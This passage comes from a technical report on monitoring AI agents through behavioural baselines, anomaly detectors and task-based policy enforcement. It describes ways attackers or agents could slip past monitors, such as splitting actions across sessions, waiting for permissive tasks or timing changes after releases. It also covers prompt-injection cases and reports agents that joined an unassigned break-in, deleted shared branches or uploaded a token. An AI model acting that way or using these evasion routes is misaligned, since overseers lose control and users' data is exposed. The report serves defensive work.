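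At 2,000 sessions the fitted curve rises by 0.29 new sequences per session, but the Good–Turing estimate from step 1 is 0.35, a larger gap than sampling error would normally produce. The list is growing faster than the curve at the end of the trial, so the team has no reason yet to expect an early slowdown. The exact number of years hardly matters, because even a tenth of 24 years is longer than the company is likely to keep the same model.

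If sessions are independent random draws, the exponent b also indicates how steeply frequency falls from common patterns to rare ones. *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (2013) explains that when the frequency of the pattern in rank R falls as 1/R^α, b is 1/α. A b of 0.6 corresponds to an α of about 1.67, so the tenth most common sequence would be about 46 times rarer than the most common. Such an agent has a few common routines and a very long tail of rare ones that produce the alerts.

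Narrow behaviour can settle after few records. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had AI agents write programs for games and office work, then built a monitor from records of each program's normal runs. In the arcade game Seaquest, the false-alarm rate fell from 9.4% with five reference runs to 6.3% with ten and 3.3% with 20. In Craftax, an open-ended survival game, the same monitor flagged 68% of long runs in which nothing had changed. Run length contributed to this, because the false-alarm rate was only 4% in a version with shorter episodes.

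### Step 3: How much the task explains

The sequences may vary because the agent is erratic or because its work is varied. To find out, the team labels each session with its task and divides the entropy of the sequences into two parts:

H(S) = H(S|T) + I(S;T).

Here S is the tool sequence and T is the task. The conditional entropy H(S|T) measures how much the tool sequence varies within a task, and the mutual information I(S;T) measures how much knowing the task reduces uncertainty about the sequence.

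Three simple agents, each with four equally common tasks, show how this works:

| Agent | Total, in bits | Remaining once the task is known | Explained by the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one fixed sequence for each task, all different | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B: the same four sequences in every task, all equally likely | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C: two equally likely sequences for each task, all different | 3 | 1 | 2 |

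Agents A and B produce the same four sequences in the same proportions, so a single baseline for all tasks can't distinguish them. With a baseline for each task, the team could flag agent A whenever it used its invoice sequence while booking a room, but agent B's four baselines would be identical.

*Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (Arigbabu, 2026) presents software that computes the entropy of whole trajectories from agents' traces. In a test with artificial traces, an agent that always took the same two steps had an entropy of 0 bits, and one that could search and write code had 1.9 bits. Each figure covered 18 runs of six tasks, so it doesn't separate the agent's variation from the effect of the tasks. Arigbabu also ran a study-planning agent on two software frameworks with different language models. Both versions had an entropy of 0 because the software recorded the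 same five planning steps for every run. A team that gets a very low figure should therefore check that its log records the agent's choices.

Too many task labels can make the task look more important than it is. Suppose all 2,000 sequences are different and the team divides them at random among 100 labels, with 20 sessions each. The measured total is log2(2,000), or about 11 bits, and the amount left within each label is log2(20), or about 4.3 bits. The labels seem to explain about 6.6 bits, or 60% of the total, even though they were assigned at random. To check for this problem, the team can shuffle the real labels and repeat the calculation. Any information gain that remains is spurious. The team can also repeat identical tasks, as Yagubyan did.

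Entropy is also a poor guide to the number of alerts, because common patterns dominate it while rare ones cause the alerts. An agent that follows one routine in 99% of sessions and picks one of 1,000 others at random in the rest has an entropy of only 0.18 bits. Until the list includes most of those 1,000 routines, nearly 1% of the agent's sessions will be new.

The team therefore repeats step 1 within each task:

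| Task | Sessions in the trial | Sequences that occurred once in this task | Chance of a new sequence | Alerts a day after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice questions | 600 | 6 | 1% | 3 |
| Meeting rooms | 240 | 12 | 5% | 6 |
| Reports | 400 | 4 | 1% | 2 |
| Open-ended research | 700 | 640 | 91% | 320 |
| Task types that occurred once | 60 | 60 | – | 30 |

The last row is a Good–Turing estimate for the tasks themselves. Since 60 of the 2,000 sessions involved a type of task that appeared only once, about 3% of future sessions will involve a type with no baseline. More data on familiar tasks won't reduce that figure.

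The alerts add up to 361 a day, slightly more than the 350 from the common list. Separate lists can't produce fewer alerts than the common list, because each task's list is part of it, so any session that is new to the common list is also new to its task. Another 22 trial sessions used a sequence that was new to their task but had occurred in a different task.

With the split, the team can see where the alerts come from. Invoice questions, meeting rooms and reports make up 62% of the sessions and would produce only 11 alerts a day. The other 350 would come from research and new kinds of task, where an unfamiliar sequence is no reason for suspicion.

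### Step 4: Whether attacks differ from honest work

A stable baseline is no use if attacks look the same as honest sessions in the log. For any detector,

true-positive rate ≤ false-positive rate + TV,

where TV is the total variation distance between attacks and normal behaviour:

TV = ½ Σ |P(x | attack) − P(x | normal)|.

The sum runs over every behaviour x that the log can distinguish. The result is 0 if attacks and normal sessions produce each behaviour at the same rate, and 1 if they have no behaviours in common.

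A detector divides all possible behaviours into those it flags and those it accepts. Its true-positive rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of normal sessions it flags. TV is the largest difference between these two rates that any choice of flagged behaviours can produce, so no detector's true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by more than TV. On a graph of true positives against false positives, TV is the greatest height of the best possible detector's curve above the diagonal line of random guessing. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) uses this relationship to limit a different kind of attack.

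In the invented company, the agent uploads files in every reporting session and never otherwise. Reports make up 20% of sessions. An attacker who steals a file also has to upload it, and the log records only whether an upload took place. Attacks include an upload 100% of the time and normal sessions 20% of the time, so

TV = ½ (|1 − 0.2| + |0 − 0.8|) = 0.8.

The team could use either of these rules:

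| Rule | Honest sessions flagged | Theft outside a reporting task | Theft during a reporting task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every upload | 20%, or 200 a day | Flagged | Flagged, with 200 identical honest sessions |
| Flag uploads outside reporting tasks | None | Flagged | Missed |

The per-task rule is clearly better, but neither rule can distinguish a theft during a reporting task from an honest report. If the team accepts uploads as normal for reports, the theft goes undetected, and if it doesn't, staff have to inspect every report.

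The distance between attacks and normal behaviour is 1 outside reporting tasks and 0 within them. An attacker who knows this will wait for a reporting task. Estimates based on past attacks can be too optimistic because an attacker can choose the task where the distance is smallest.

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, uses the same inequality to calculate the cost of judging varied subjects by one rule. The paper is about software that tries to tell students' essays from AI-written ones without knowing how each student normally writes. If 10% of students write in a way that is within 0.05 of AI text, a detector that catches 80% of AI essays must wrongly flag at least

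0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 7.5%

of honest essays. If no student may face a false-positive rate above 1%, the detector can catch at most 0.01 + 0.05, or 6%, of AI essays. Garland chose these values as an illustration, but the arithmetic also applies to agents. A detector that ignores the task and catches 80% of uploads by thieves must also flag 80% of honest reporting sessions, or 16% of all sessions.

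Recording more detail can raise the distance but never lowers it. If honest reports always go to the company's own server and stolen files go elsewhere, recording the destination raises the distance within reporting tasks from 0 to 1. But more detail also raises the number of new patterns in step 1, so the best details to add are those that vary little in honest work and have to change in an attack.

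An experiment by Cao and colleagues shows how much the choice of record can matter. The agents had also written checks to warn when their programs stopped working. In Seaquest, these checks missed 52% of failures after the researchers changed the game. Cao and colleagues then kept the programs the same but had the checks examine more relations between the recorded variables. Raising the number of randomly chosen relations from 1 to 32 reduced the share of failures missed from 51% to 3.6%. When the added relations had nothing to do with the change to the game, the checks still missed 50%. These failures were accidental, and an attacker would try to leave the checked relations undisturbed.

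The distance is hard to measure. Testing a detector gives only a minimum, since a better detector might use differences that the first one missed. In Shavit's experiment with hijacked agents, behavioural baselines caught 7–12% of hijacks at a 5% false-positive rate. This gives a minimum distance of only 0.02 to 0.07, but the true distance could still be large. Checking calls against the user's request caught 76% at the same false-positive rate, so the distance is at least 0.71 when the evidence includes the request.

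Repeated attacks are easier to detect. Garland cites an earlier result that reliable detection at a distance of δ takes on the order of 1/δ² independent samples, or about 100 when δ is 0.1. A permanently compromised agent would soon produce that many sessions, but a thief may need only one.

### When the assumptions fail

The calculations assume that the mix of tasks stays the same, that the task labels are correct, and that nobody updates the model.

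The mix of tasks could change as soon as the company releases the agent, because the staff in the trial may not be typical. If research rose from 35% to 50% of sessions and the other tasks kept the same proportions relative to each other, the share of sessions that are new to their task would rise from 36% to 49%, even though the agent did each task exactly as before. The estimates for individual tasks would still hold, which is a good reason to keep them separate.

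Good–Turing also requires the sessions to be a fair sample. If every employee submits each request twice and the agent does the same thing both times, no pattern occurs exactly once, so the estimate is zero even if every new request brings a new pattern. The team can check for this by building the list from the first six weeks of the trial and counting the sessions in the last two weeks whose patterns are not on it. Imenkamp and colleagues note that some dependence between events does no harm, provided each pattern still appears in about its usual proportion.

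Wrong task labels cause both false alerts and missed attacks. If the labelling software mislabels 5% of the 200 reporting sessions each day, the upload rule will raise ten false alerts a day. The rule will also miss a theft in an invoice session labelled as a report. Mistakes in the trial data last longer, because a report labelled as an invoice question adds uploads to the baseline for invoice work. If the software takes the label from text that an attacker can write, such as an incoming email, the attacker can choose the most permissive baseline.

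A new model may change everything the team has measured, so the count should start again. If the company replaced its model every six months, the tool sequences would never settle. According to the fitted curve, 4.7% of sessions would still have a new tool sequence after 180,000 sessions, when the next model would arrive.

Even harmless changes can cause many alerts. When Cao and colleagues changed the environment without causing a program to fail, their monitor raised an alarm in 52% to 69% of cases in three test domains. Using coverage to decide when a new baseline is ready could shorten the disruption. Imenkamp and colleagues do something similar with business logs, adjusting how much recent data they keep based on its estimated coverage. But a baseline that is ready sooner has had less time to capture rare but legitimate work.

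### Choosing a baseline

Before using the results, the team has to decide how many alerts its staff can read. It should also choose the coarsest description of behaviour that would still reveal the attacks it cares about, since a low novelty rate is of little use if the description hides those attacks.

| | One baseline for the agent | One for each task | No baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patterns | Few across all sessions | Few within familiar tasks, and few new task types | Many even within a single task |
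| Time to settle | Well before the next model update | Well before the next update for each task | Longer than the life of the model |
| Entropy | The task explains little, and total variation is low | The task explains most of it | Much remains once the task is known |
| Task labels | Not needed | Accurate, and beyond an attacker's control | Don't help |
| Attacks | Differ from normal behaviour in every task | Differ from normal behaviour in the same task | Look like honest work in the same task |

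A team should choose "no baseline" if any entry in the last column applies, except the one on labels. It can make this choice separately for each task.

For the invented agent, a single list of tool sequences covering all tasks is not feasible. Separate lists would be practical for invoice questions, meeting rooms and reports, and would produce 11 alerts a day in total. If one session in 10,000 were an attack, these tasks would contain about one attack every 16 days, so staff would read around 180 false alerts for each real attack, even if the lists caught every attack. But the lists would miss the invoice sent to a stranger and the file stolen during a report. Research and new kinds of task, which make up 38% of sessions, would need different protection.

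## Products that build baselines for agents

By late 2026, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business AWS and the security company Exabeam all offered or recommended some form of anomaly detection for agents. According to their documentation, their baselines mostly track totals, such as the number of tool calls, and first-time events, such as a sign-in to an unfamiliar system. Totals stabilise more easily than the order in which an agent uses its tools, but they leave out more detail about what the agent did.

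### Google's statistical filter

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection was in private preview in September 2026, so customers had to apply for access. It works only on agents that developers build with Google's own kit and run on its platform. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, it has three layers:

1. Statistical models and small machine-learning models scan all traffic and pick out unusual sessions.
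2. A language model reads those sessions, decides whether each is a threat, and explains why.
3. A closer analysis examines individual tool calls and their arguments.

Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* gives the example of an inventory agent with a tool that lists items. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent keeps calling the tool, starting further down the list each time, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call fails or breaks an explicit rule. The statistical pass flags the session for the number and repetition of its calls. The language model then analyses the exchange and classifies it as systematic copying of the catalogue. It reports "resource exhaustion" of critical severity, with a probability of 95%.

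That 95% is the system's own estimate for one finding, not a measured share of correct alerts. Someone doing a stocktake might make the same request. The trace shows that the user copied the catalogue, but not whether they were allowed to. Sommer and Paxson described this semantic gap in network monitoring.

The filter keeps false alerts and costs down. Suppose it passes 2% of 100,000 honest sessions to the language model, which wrongly confirms 1% of them. The model reads 2,000 sessions and raises 20 false alerts. If it read every session and made the same share of mistakes, it would raise 1,000. (Its error rate on the filtered sessions would probably be higher than average, since they are the odd ones.)

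Missed attacks accumulate in the same way. If the filter flags 30% of attacks and the language model confirms 90% of those, the system catches 27%. A better language model could not raise this above 30%, because it receives only the attacks that the filter flags.

If the filter relies mainly on volume and repetition, as in the example, an attacker can stay below its threshold. Copying a catalogue of 10,000 items takes 100 calls, which the attacker could spread over 50 sessions of two calls each. Sending the invoice to a stranger takes the same three calls as an honest reply. The language model might detect the wrong address, but the filter would not flag those calls for it to review.

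The analysis also runs outside the live session, so it doesn't slow the agent down but can't stop the action it is analysing. Developers can use a finding to block later calls, which might interrupt the copying of a catalogue but would come too late to stop a single email.

### Two to four weeks of metrics

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting metrics for each agent over two to four weeks. The metrics include how often the agent selects each tool, completes its task, and passes a case to a person. CloudWatch, the AWS monitoring service, then learns a normal range for each metric.

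The right metrics depend on the agent. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* suggests counting outgoing emails for a customer-support agent and commands executed for a coding agent. A generic threshold for both would cause false alarms or miss misuse.

Two to four weeks may be long enough to learn an average but not a list of tool sequences. At 1,000 sessions a day, the office agent in the previous section would complete 28,000 sessions in four weeks. According to the fitted curve, about 10% of its sessions would still contain a new sequence by then. The AWS guidance sets the learning period in weeks, whereas pH kept learning until a program had stopped producing new patterns.

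### What Exabeam and Microsoft compare with the past

When Exabeam launched its agent product, its chief AI officer, Steve Wilson, emphasised "understanding what normal behavior looks like for agents", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Exabeam helps teams assess their security posture around AI usage*. The product's February 2026 feature brief, *Agent Behavior Analytics*, describes a narrower approach, with five models for detecting risky actions, such as first-time actions and guardrail violations, "instead of profiling individual agents".

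According to Exabeam's July 2026 white paper, also titled *Agent Behavior Analytics*, a baseline usually takes about 14 days to build, although some rules need 7 or 28. Rules that depend on the baseline stay off until it is ready. Exabeam's sample rules for AI flag an unusual number of requests or tokens, or the first time a user invokes an agent's tool. Several of these rules describe how people use agents more than how the agents work.

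Exabeam also describes an insider who reconfigures an agent to steal customer data. The agent has its own user account, and Exabeam says that baselining "applies immediately". Given the learning period Exabeam describes, that can be true only if the agent has already been running for long enough. In another scenario, an attacker takes over a code-review agent, which then approves changes without analysing the code. Exabeam lists detecting that sequence among the features it is still building.

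Microsoft monitors agents through Entra, its system for managing identities. It lists six detections, two of which explicitly compare an agent with its own past. One flags access to resources the agent doesn't usually use, and the other flags a jump in sign-ins. Both work offline, after the event. For its detection of unusual travel by human users, Microsoft specifies a learning period of 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes first. It specifies no such period for agents.

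If an agent's job is narrow, the list of resources it uses should settle fairly quickly. But an agent that emails an invoice to a stranger uses its normal mailbox and files, so neither comparison would reveal the email. Microsoft's system can also become more permissive, because when an administrator marks an alert as "confirm safe", it avoids flagging similar activity in future.

### Finding the agent in the logs

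With pH, the operating system always identified the program that made a system call, but company logs often don't show which agent took an action. Exabeam gives the example of an agent that appears as "API_KEY_12345" in a code repository, "svc-agent-bot" in a database and "agent.service@company.com" in the email system. A monitor that treats these as three identities builds three baselines, none of which contains the agent's full sequence of steps.

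The opposite problem arises when several agents share an account, because each agent can do anything the others do without departing from their combined baseline. Similarly, if an agent uses a user's permissions to open 300 files for a report, the log may show only that the user opened them. PowerDMARC points out that Microsoft's agent protection applies to agents with their own identities, and that agents acting through a user's permissions need separate controls.

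Exabeam therefore recommends giving agents their own user accounts where possible. It concedes that this isn't practical for every agent, particularly those that need several kinds of credentials.

Some agents don't run long enough to have a baseline. Exabeam acknowledges that an agent created for one task may run for hours or days and never complete the learning period, so only rules that need no history can apply. In Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, one software company's security chief described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. The security team might see the network traffic but be unable to tell which agent produced it.

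Some agents run on Kubernetes, a system for managing software in containers, which runs them in temporary units called pods. A pod may last only minutes or hours, so a baseline for each one would rarely get past its learning phase. In *AI Workload Baseline and Drift Detection*, Hirschberg (2026), who co-founded the security company ARMO, attaches the baseline to the deployment, the lasting definition from which Kubernetes creates the pods. Each new pod inherits what the monitor learned from earlier ones.

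Hirschberg claims that the convergence problem "disappears" with pooling. Pooling solves the shortage of data, but it doesn't make the work less varied. The invented office agent's list of tool sequences was still growing after 2,000 pooled sessions.

### After a new model, prompt or tool

AWS recommends continually updating baselines, using weekly windows for agents that developers are still changing and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. It also advises comparing anomalies with release dates. This helps staff explain an alert, but the baseline window still contains behaviour from before the release.

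Suppose an agent makes four tool calls per session on average, with a standard deviation of one. A new model raises the average to eight, with the same spread. The monitor uses the past 28 days and accepts anything within two standard deviations of the average. (CloudWatch uses a more complicated method to set its range.)

| Days since the change | Average in the window | Standard deviation | Accepted number of calls |
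|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 to 6 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 1 to 9 |
| 14 | 6 | 2.2 | 1.5 to 10.5 |
| 21 | 7 | 2 | 3 to 11 |
| 28 | 8 | 1 | 6 to 10 |

At first the monitor flags nearly every honest session. A week later it accepts most of them, but only because its range has doubled. After two weeks the range is at its widest, and the monitor still accepts sessions of two to five calls, which would be abnormal for the new model.

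Starting a new baseline avoids this mixture. Boomi, which makes software for connecting business systems, identifies an agent by its name, package version and runtime. Its *Detecting anomalies* describes a separate 30-day average and standard deviation for each combination, so a new package version appears to get a new baseline. Boomi judges new agents on whatever data it has, so its early ranges will be unreliable. It also advertises "proactive monitoring", but calculates anomalies only while someone is logged in to its control panel.

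If every release restarted a two-week learning period, an agent with a new release every two weeks would never have a finished baseline. It would lack one 47% of the time with a release every 30 days, and 16% of the time with a release every 90 days. Hirschberg writes that models, prompts and tools change weekly or even daily.

His own approach is to keep the baseline and check whether a recorded release explains the change. In one of his examples, a data-analysis agent starts using a new access role two hours after its developers revise a prompt. The timing fits, but a new prompt doesn't normally require new permissions, so someone should investigate. The check depends on a complete record of releases. An attacker who knows the release schedule could also act just after a release and choose changes that the release would plausibly explain.

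### Whether agents are more predictable than people

Vendors disagree about how predictable agents are. AdminDroid describes agents as following "consistent, predictable operational routines". An Exabeam article on agents as insiders lists predictable behaviour among the assumptions that agents break, and TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence* describes people, rather than agents, as "creatures of habit". Dean Sysman, co-founder of the security company Axonius, says in ITPro's *Systems are deterministic, people are probabilistic* that AI is both deterministic, like computer systems, and probabilistic, like people.

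Salesforce has some evidence that agents are more predictable. Its customers build agents for their own businesses on its Agentforce platform, where more than 12,000 agents are active each day. *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* (Rittinghouse and Huang, 2026) describes how the company monitors these agents without reading customers' prompts. The detector compares each session with the past behaviour of the user, the agent and the customer's organisation. It checks how often the agent queries a database, how much of the data it retrieves, and whether it accesses fields that agents rarely use.

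A detailed summary of the talk *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* reports that baselines for agents produced substantially fewer false positives than baselines for users alone, because an agent's logic is more constrained, but it gives no figures. The team also tried measuring the complexity of each database query, but abandoned this because agents write the queries themselves, so complexity reflected an agent's design more than anyone's intentions.

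AdminDroid's description suits an Agentforce agent that looks up orders for one company, which resembles the clinic agent that TraceAegis monitored. Exabeam's description better suits a coding agent or a general office assistant. Exabeam warns that two runs of the same workflow may produce "completely different sequences of actions". Yagubyan found less variation on short office tasks, where tool order was mostly stable, but the warning fits the long coding tasks on which Bjarnason and colleagues saw runs diverge almost at once.

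Whether a baseline settles also depends on its level of detail. A coding agent may use a different sequence of commands every time and still work in the same three repositories. Exabeam argues that companies need behavioural analytics because variable sequences make fixed rules inadequate. But if the sequences differ completely from run to run, a baseline of sequences won't settle, and only a baseline of coarser measures, such as which repositories the agent uses, might.

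### What customers report

Abnormal AI's *2026 State of Behavioral Security Report* gives some idea of how customers see the problem. It is based on a survey of 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, according to IT Brew. Abnormal AI sells behavioural security products, so it has an interest in the results.

Nearly half of the respondents rated their organisations "not at all effective" at establishing and maintaining baselines for agents, while about two in five rated them very or extremely effective, which leaves few in between. Only about half of the organisations had baselines for agents, so the split may partly reflect which ones have tried to build them. The ratings are also respondents' opinions rather than measurements of how well the detectors work.

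About 72% of respondents said their organisations were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities, such as agents and service accounts, than from people. That is hard to reconcile with the 76% who kept baselines for user sign-ins, far more than kept them for agents. Patricia Titus, a security executive at Abnormal AI, blamed the difficulty with agents on companies not knowing which agents they have or who is responsible for them.

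Respondents most often named false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity as obstacles to wider use of baselines. Just over half said their organisations typically needed at least four hours to investigate and resolve an anomaly. This is elapsed time and includes repairs, but the five minutes per alert assumed in the earlier calculations may still be too low.

### Missing false-positive rates

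Google Cloud, AWS, Exabeam, Microsoft and Boomi give no false-positive rates in their documentation for these products. Google has published them for Facade, its internal detector for insider threats, so at least some large organisations can measure them.

Salesforce comes closest, with fewer than 30 alerts a day from about 1.8 million prompts and 12,000 active agents. That is about one alert a day per 400 agents, or one per 60,000 prompts, though the detector scores sessions, which may each contain many prompts. Staff can handle 30 alerts a day even if every one is false. But the team adjusts the detector to produce the number of alerts it wants, and a low number doesn't show how many attacks the detector misses. The team was still working on a way to score past alerts as right or wrong. It also expects extra noise during a new agent's first 14 days.

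False alarms do more harm when software acts on them automatically. AWS recommends revoking an agent's credentials when an anomaly is severe enough, and requiring more than one person to approve restoring them. If 0.1% of honest sessions triggered this response, the company with 100,000 sessions a day would cut off working agents about 100 times a day. Salesforce plans to test its detector against staged attacks before letting it shut down customers' agents.

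Google is working on a feature that will let customers write their own detectors and test them on past traffic. A buyer could run a similar test on any product that accepts old logs by giving it a month of sessions that staff believe are harmless and counting the alerts. To estimate how many attacks the product misses, the buyer would have to add attacks to the logs, including some that use the agent's normal tools in their normal order.

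## Judging an agent's actions by its assignment

Past behaviour is a poor guide for the 38% of the invented office agent's sessions spent on open-ended research and new kinds of request. A monitor can instead check whether the agent had a reason for what it did. A log entry can show that an agent opened a file, and Help Net Security points out that the assignment helps explain why.

Besides history, a monitor can compare an action with:

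- the task the user gave the agent, such as answering a customer's question about an invoice
- the permissions that task needs, such as reading that invoice and emailing that customer
- fixed prohibitions that apply to every task, such as never emailing payroll files outside the company.

### Sending a file outside the company

Suppose the office agent opens a sales forecast and emails it to someone outside the company. A history-based check looks at whether the agent has done this before. An assignment-based check looks at what the user asked for. The table compares them in four situations:

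| Request and action | Baseline of tool order | Baseline of recipients | Check against the assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks the agent to send the forecast to a new accountant, and it does | Accepts | Flags | Accepts |
| The user asks for a summary, but text hidden in the file makes the agent email it to a stranger | Accepts | Flags | Flags |
| The same, but the email goes to a supplier the agent often writes to | Accepts | Accepts | Flags |
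| The user says "get this to whoever needs it", and the agent picks an outside consultant | Accepts | Flags if the consultant is new | Unclear |

The agent often reads a file and then sends an email, so the baseline of tool order accepts all four cases. The baseline of recipients flags the legitimate email to the new accountant but misses the theft by a familiar supplier. The assignment distinguishes these two cases, much as the task label distinguished uploads in the earlier calculation. It doesn't settle the last case, because the user never said who should get the file.

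A fixed rule against sending forecasts outside the company would block all four emails, including the one the user wanted. Such rules work best for actions that no legitimate task requires.

### Specifications from the 1990s

Researchers were already comparing programs with their intended behaviour in the 1990s. *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs* (Ko, 1995) describes a monitor that checks each program against a written specification and reports anything the program does outside it. Each specification is based on the program's function, the system's security policy and general security principles.

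This method needs no training period, so it doesn't matter whether a baseline would settle. It can also detect attacks on undiscovered flaws, because the specification describes what the program should do. Ko, Ruschitzka and Levitt (1997) wrote specifications for 15 Unix programs that run with root privileges. *Specification-based Techniques* describes a later project that did the same for several programs, including a web server and the printing program lpr.

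Each of these programs had a limited job, so one specification could cover all its legitimate work. An office agent's work is too varied for that, because a specification that allowed everything it might need to do would also allow most attacks. It needs a new specification for each task, and nobody has time to write thousands of these a day by hand.

### How Progent writes and enforces a policy

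Two systems from 2025 use a language model to write the specification, which they call a policy. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe one that works as follows:

1. A language model reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes rules for which tools the agent may call and with which arguments.
2. Ordinary software checks every tool call against the rules. It applies prohibitions first, then permissions, and blocks any call that matches no rule. The agent receives an explanation and can try something else.
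3. After each call, the model decides whether the policy may need to change. It makes this decision without seeing what the tool returned, since that text could come from an attacker. If the answer is yes, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
4. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, compares the two policies. A new policy that only removes permissions takes effect at once. One that adds any permission needs approval.

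In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. One item on the list is to post a summary of recent emails on Slack, a messaging service, so the model proposes adding tools to read emails, look up the user's Slack name and post a message. These additions need approval. Once the agent has found the name, the model narrows the Slack rule to that one recipient, a change that needs no approval.

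One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the model follows the instruction, it may propose adding the email-sending tool, but the solver detects the new permission and the approver can refuse it.

If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A new policy that removed ten permissions and added one would therefore still need approval. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only shrink. New traces, by contrast, mostly made TraceAegis's profile more permissive.

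Companies can also add fixed rules that a task's policy can't override, such as one that protects payroll files however the user words a request.

### Effects on attacks and on completed tasks

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, the security benchmark described earlier, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. They always allowed tools that only read non-sensitive information.

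| Set-up | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates allowed, with every new permission approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every new permission | 0% |

The first policy alone prevented most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The paper's main result, an attack success rate of 1.0%, comes from the set-up that approved new permissions automatically. No one refused any, so the result measures how well the model wrote policies. The rate stayed below 5% when other models wrote the policies.

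On another benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining successful attacks used malicious tools with names and descriptions much like those of legitimate ones. Handwritten rules that specified which tools to trust brought the rate to zero.

Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. Tests of the second system, Conseca, show more clearly how policies can reduce task completion. In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) ran an agent five times on each of 20 computer tasks, such as backing up important files by email.

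| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0 |
| Fixed: anything except deleting | 12.2 |
| Conseca: written for each task | 12.0 |
| Fixed: no changes to files or emails | 0 |

Conseca's agent completed two fewer tasks than the unrestricted agent, a loss of one in seven. Some of the blocked steps weren't strictly necessary, such as creating an empty file before writing a summary, but the agent failed to find another way. The agent used Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a newer model might find alternatives more easily.

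Tsai and Bagdasarian also planted an email asking for all messages about urgent security flaws to be forwarded to an employee. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca allowed forwarding for just one task, in which the user had asked the agent to do what the urgent emails requested. This was a small test with a single planted email, but a fixed rule could not have allowed forwarding for that task and blocked it for the others.

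### Snowflake's two-stage detector

Progent and Conseca check an action before it happens. In October 2026 Snowflake, a cloud data company, described a detector that reviews an agent's whole trace. The detector looks for agents that exceed their assignment and for users who deliberately misuse agents.

Software first removes access keys and user identities from the trace. Like Google's lightweight filter, a small language model then screens the trace and passes on anything that looks dangerous. A more capable model reviews what is passed on, using added context such as the user's role in the organisation and their permissions. Each model gives a decision, the evidence for it, a short explanation and a confidence score.

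All the results are Snowflake's own. In a three-week trial, the company ran the detector on about 6,000 sessions from staff who test its security by attacking it. At first the detector found risky activity by all of these users. After it took into account what they were allowed to attack, it issued no alerts.

This trial is the only comparison that shows the effect of context, and Snowflake doesn't report accuracy with and without it. The trial suggests that context can remove false alarms. It doesn't show that the detector would catch a tester who went beyond the permitted targets, because a detector that ignored the whole team would also have issued no alerts.

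The authorised target also separated permitted from forbidden activity in July 2026, when OpenAI assigned agents to exploit test software and some broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes. The agents' assigned work included attack-like activity, but Hugging Face was not an assigned target. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents joined the attack despite recognising this.

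In a second trial, Snowflake analysed about 12,000 traces from ordinary engineering staff. The detector flagged three people. One had an agent that had shut down a process for every user of a shared workspace. The other two were false alarms, caused by software development that resembled network scanning. Three other language models also reviewed every trace, including those the detector had accepted, and people examined the cases on which the models disagreed. This review could find incidents the detector had missed, unless all three models missed them too, but Snowflake doesn't report a detection rate.

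The company now runs the detector on about 18,000 traces a day and says it flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most 36. At five minutes each, reading the flagged traces would take up to three hours.

### Blocking an action before it happens

Anthropic uses a similar two-stage design in auto mode, a setting for its coding agent Claude Code that checks actions against what the user intended. It developed auto mode partly because of its own incidents. With no attacker involved, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository in one incident, and an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster in another.

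Users can define which websites, repositories and storage count as internal. The default is only the repository they are working in. Anthropic's figures, as summarised by gu-log (2026) and in BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?*, show what the second stage gains and loses:

| | Legitimate calls blocked, out of 10,000 | Overeager actions missed, out of 52 |
|---|---|---|
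| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the share of real problems missed. If errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call would still lead to at least one wrongly blocked call in about 12% of sessions with 31 tool calls, the average in the coding experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues.

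However, a wrong block may take less human effort than a false alert, because no analyst has to read it. A blocked agent usually finds a safer way or asks the user, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand.

### Vague assignments

A request such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow" contains little detail from which to write a policy. The agent probably needs access to the calendar, emails and files, but it is unclear whether the user wants it to send anyone an agenda. A cautious policy could let the agent read widely but make it ask before sending anything. This would limit the damage from a hidden instruction, but would occasionally interrupt the user.

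A user can also let someone else's text define the assignment. If a user asks an agent to carry out Alice's to-do list and an attacker controls Alice's account, the attacker can add an instruction to send them the inbox. Because the user authorised the list, the theft appears to be part of the task. A fixed prohibition on sending the whole inbox outside the company would still block it.

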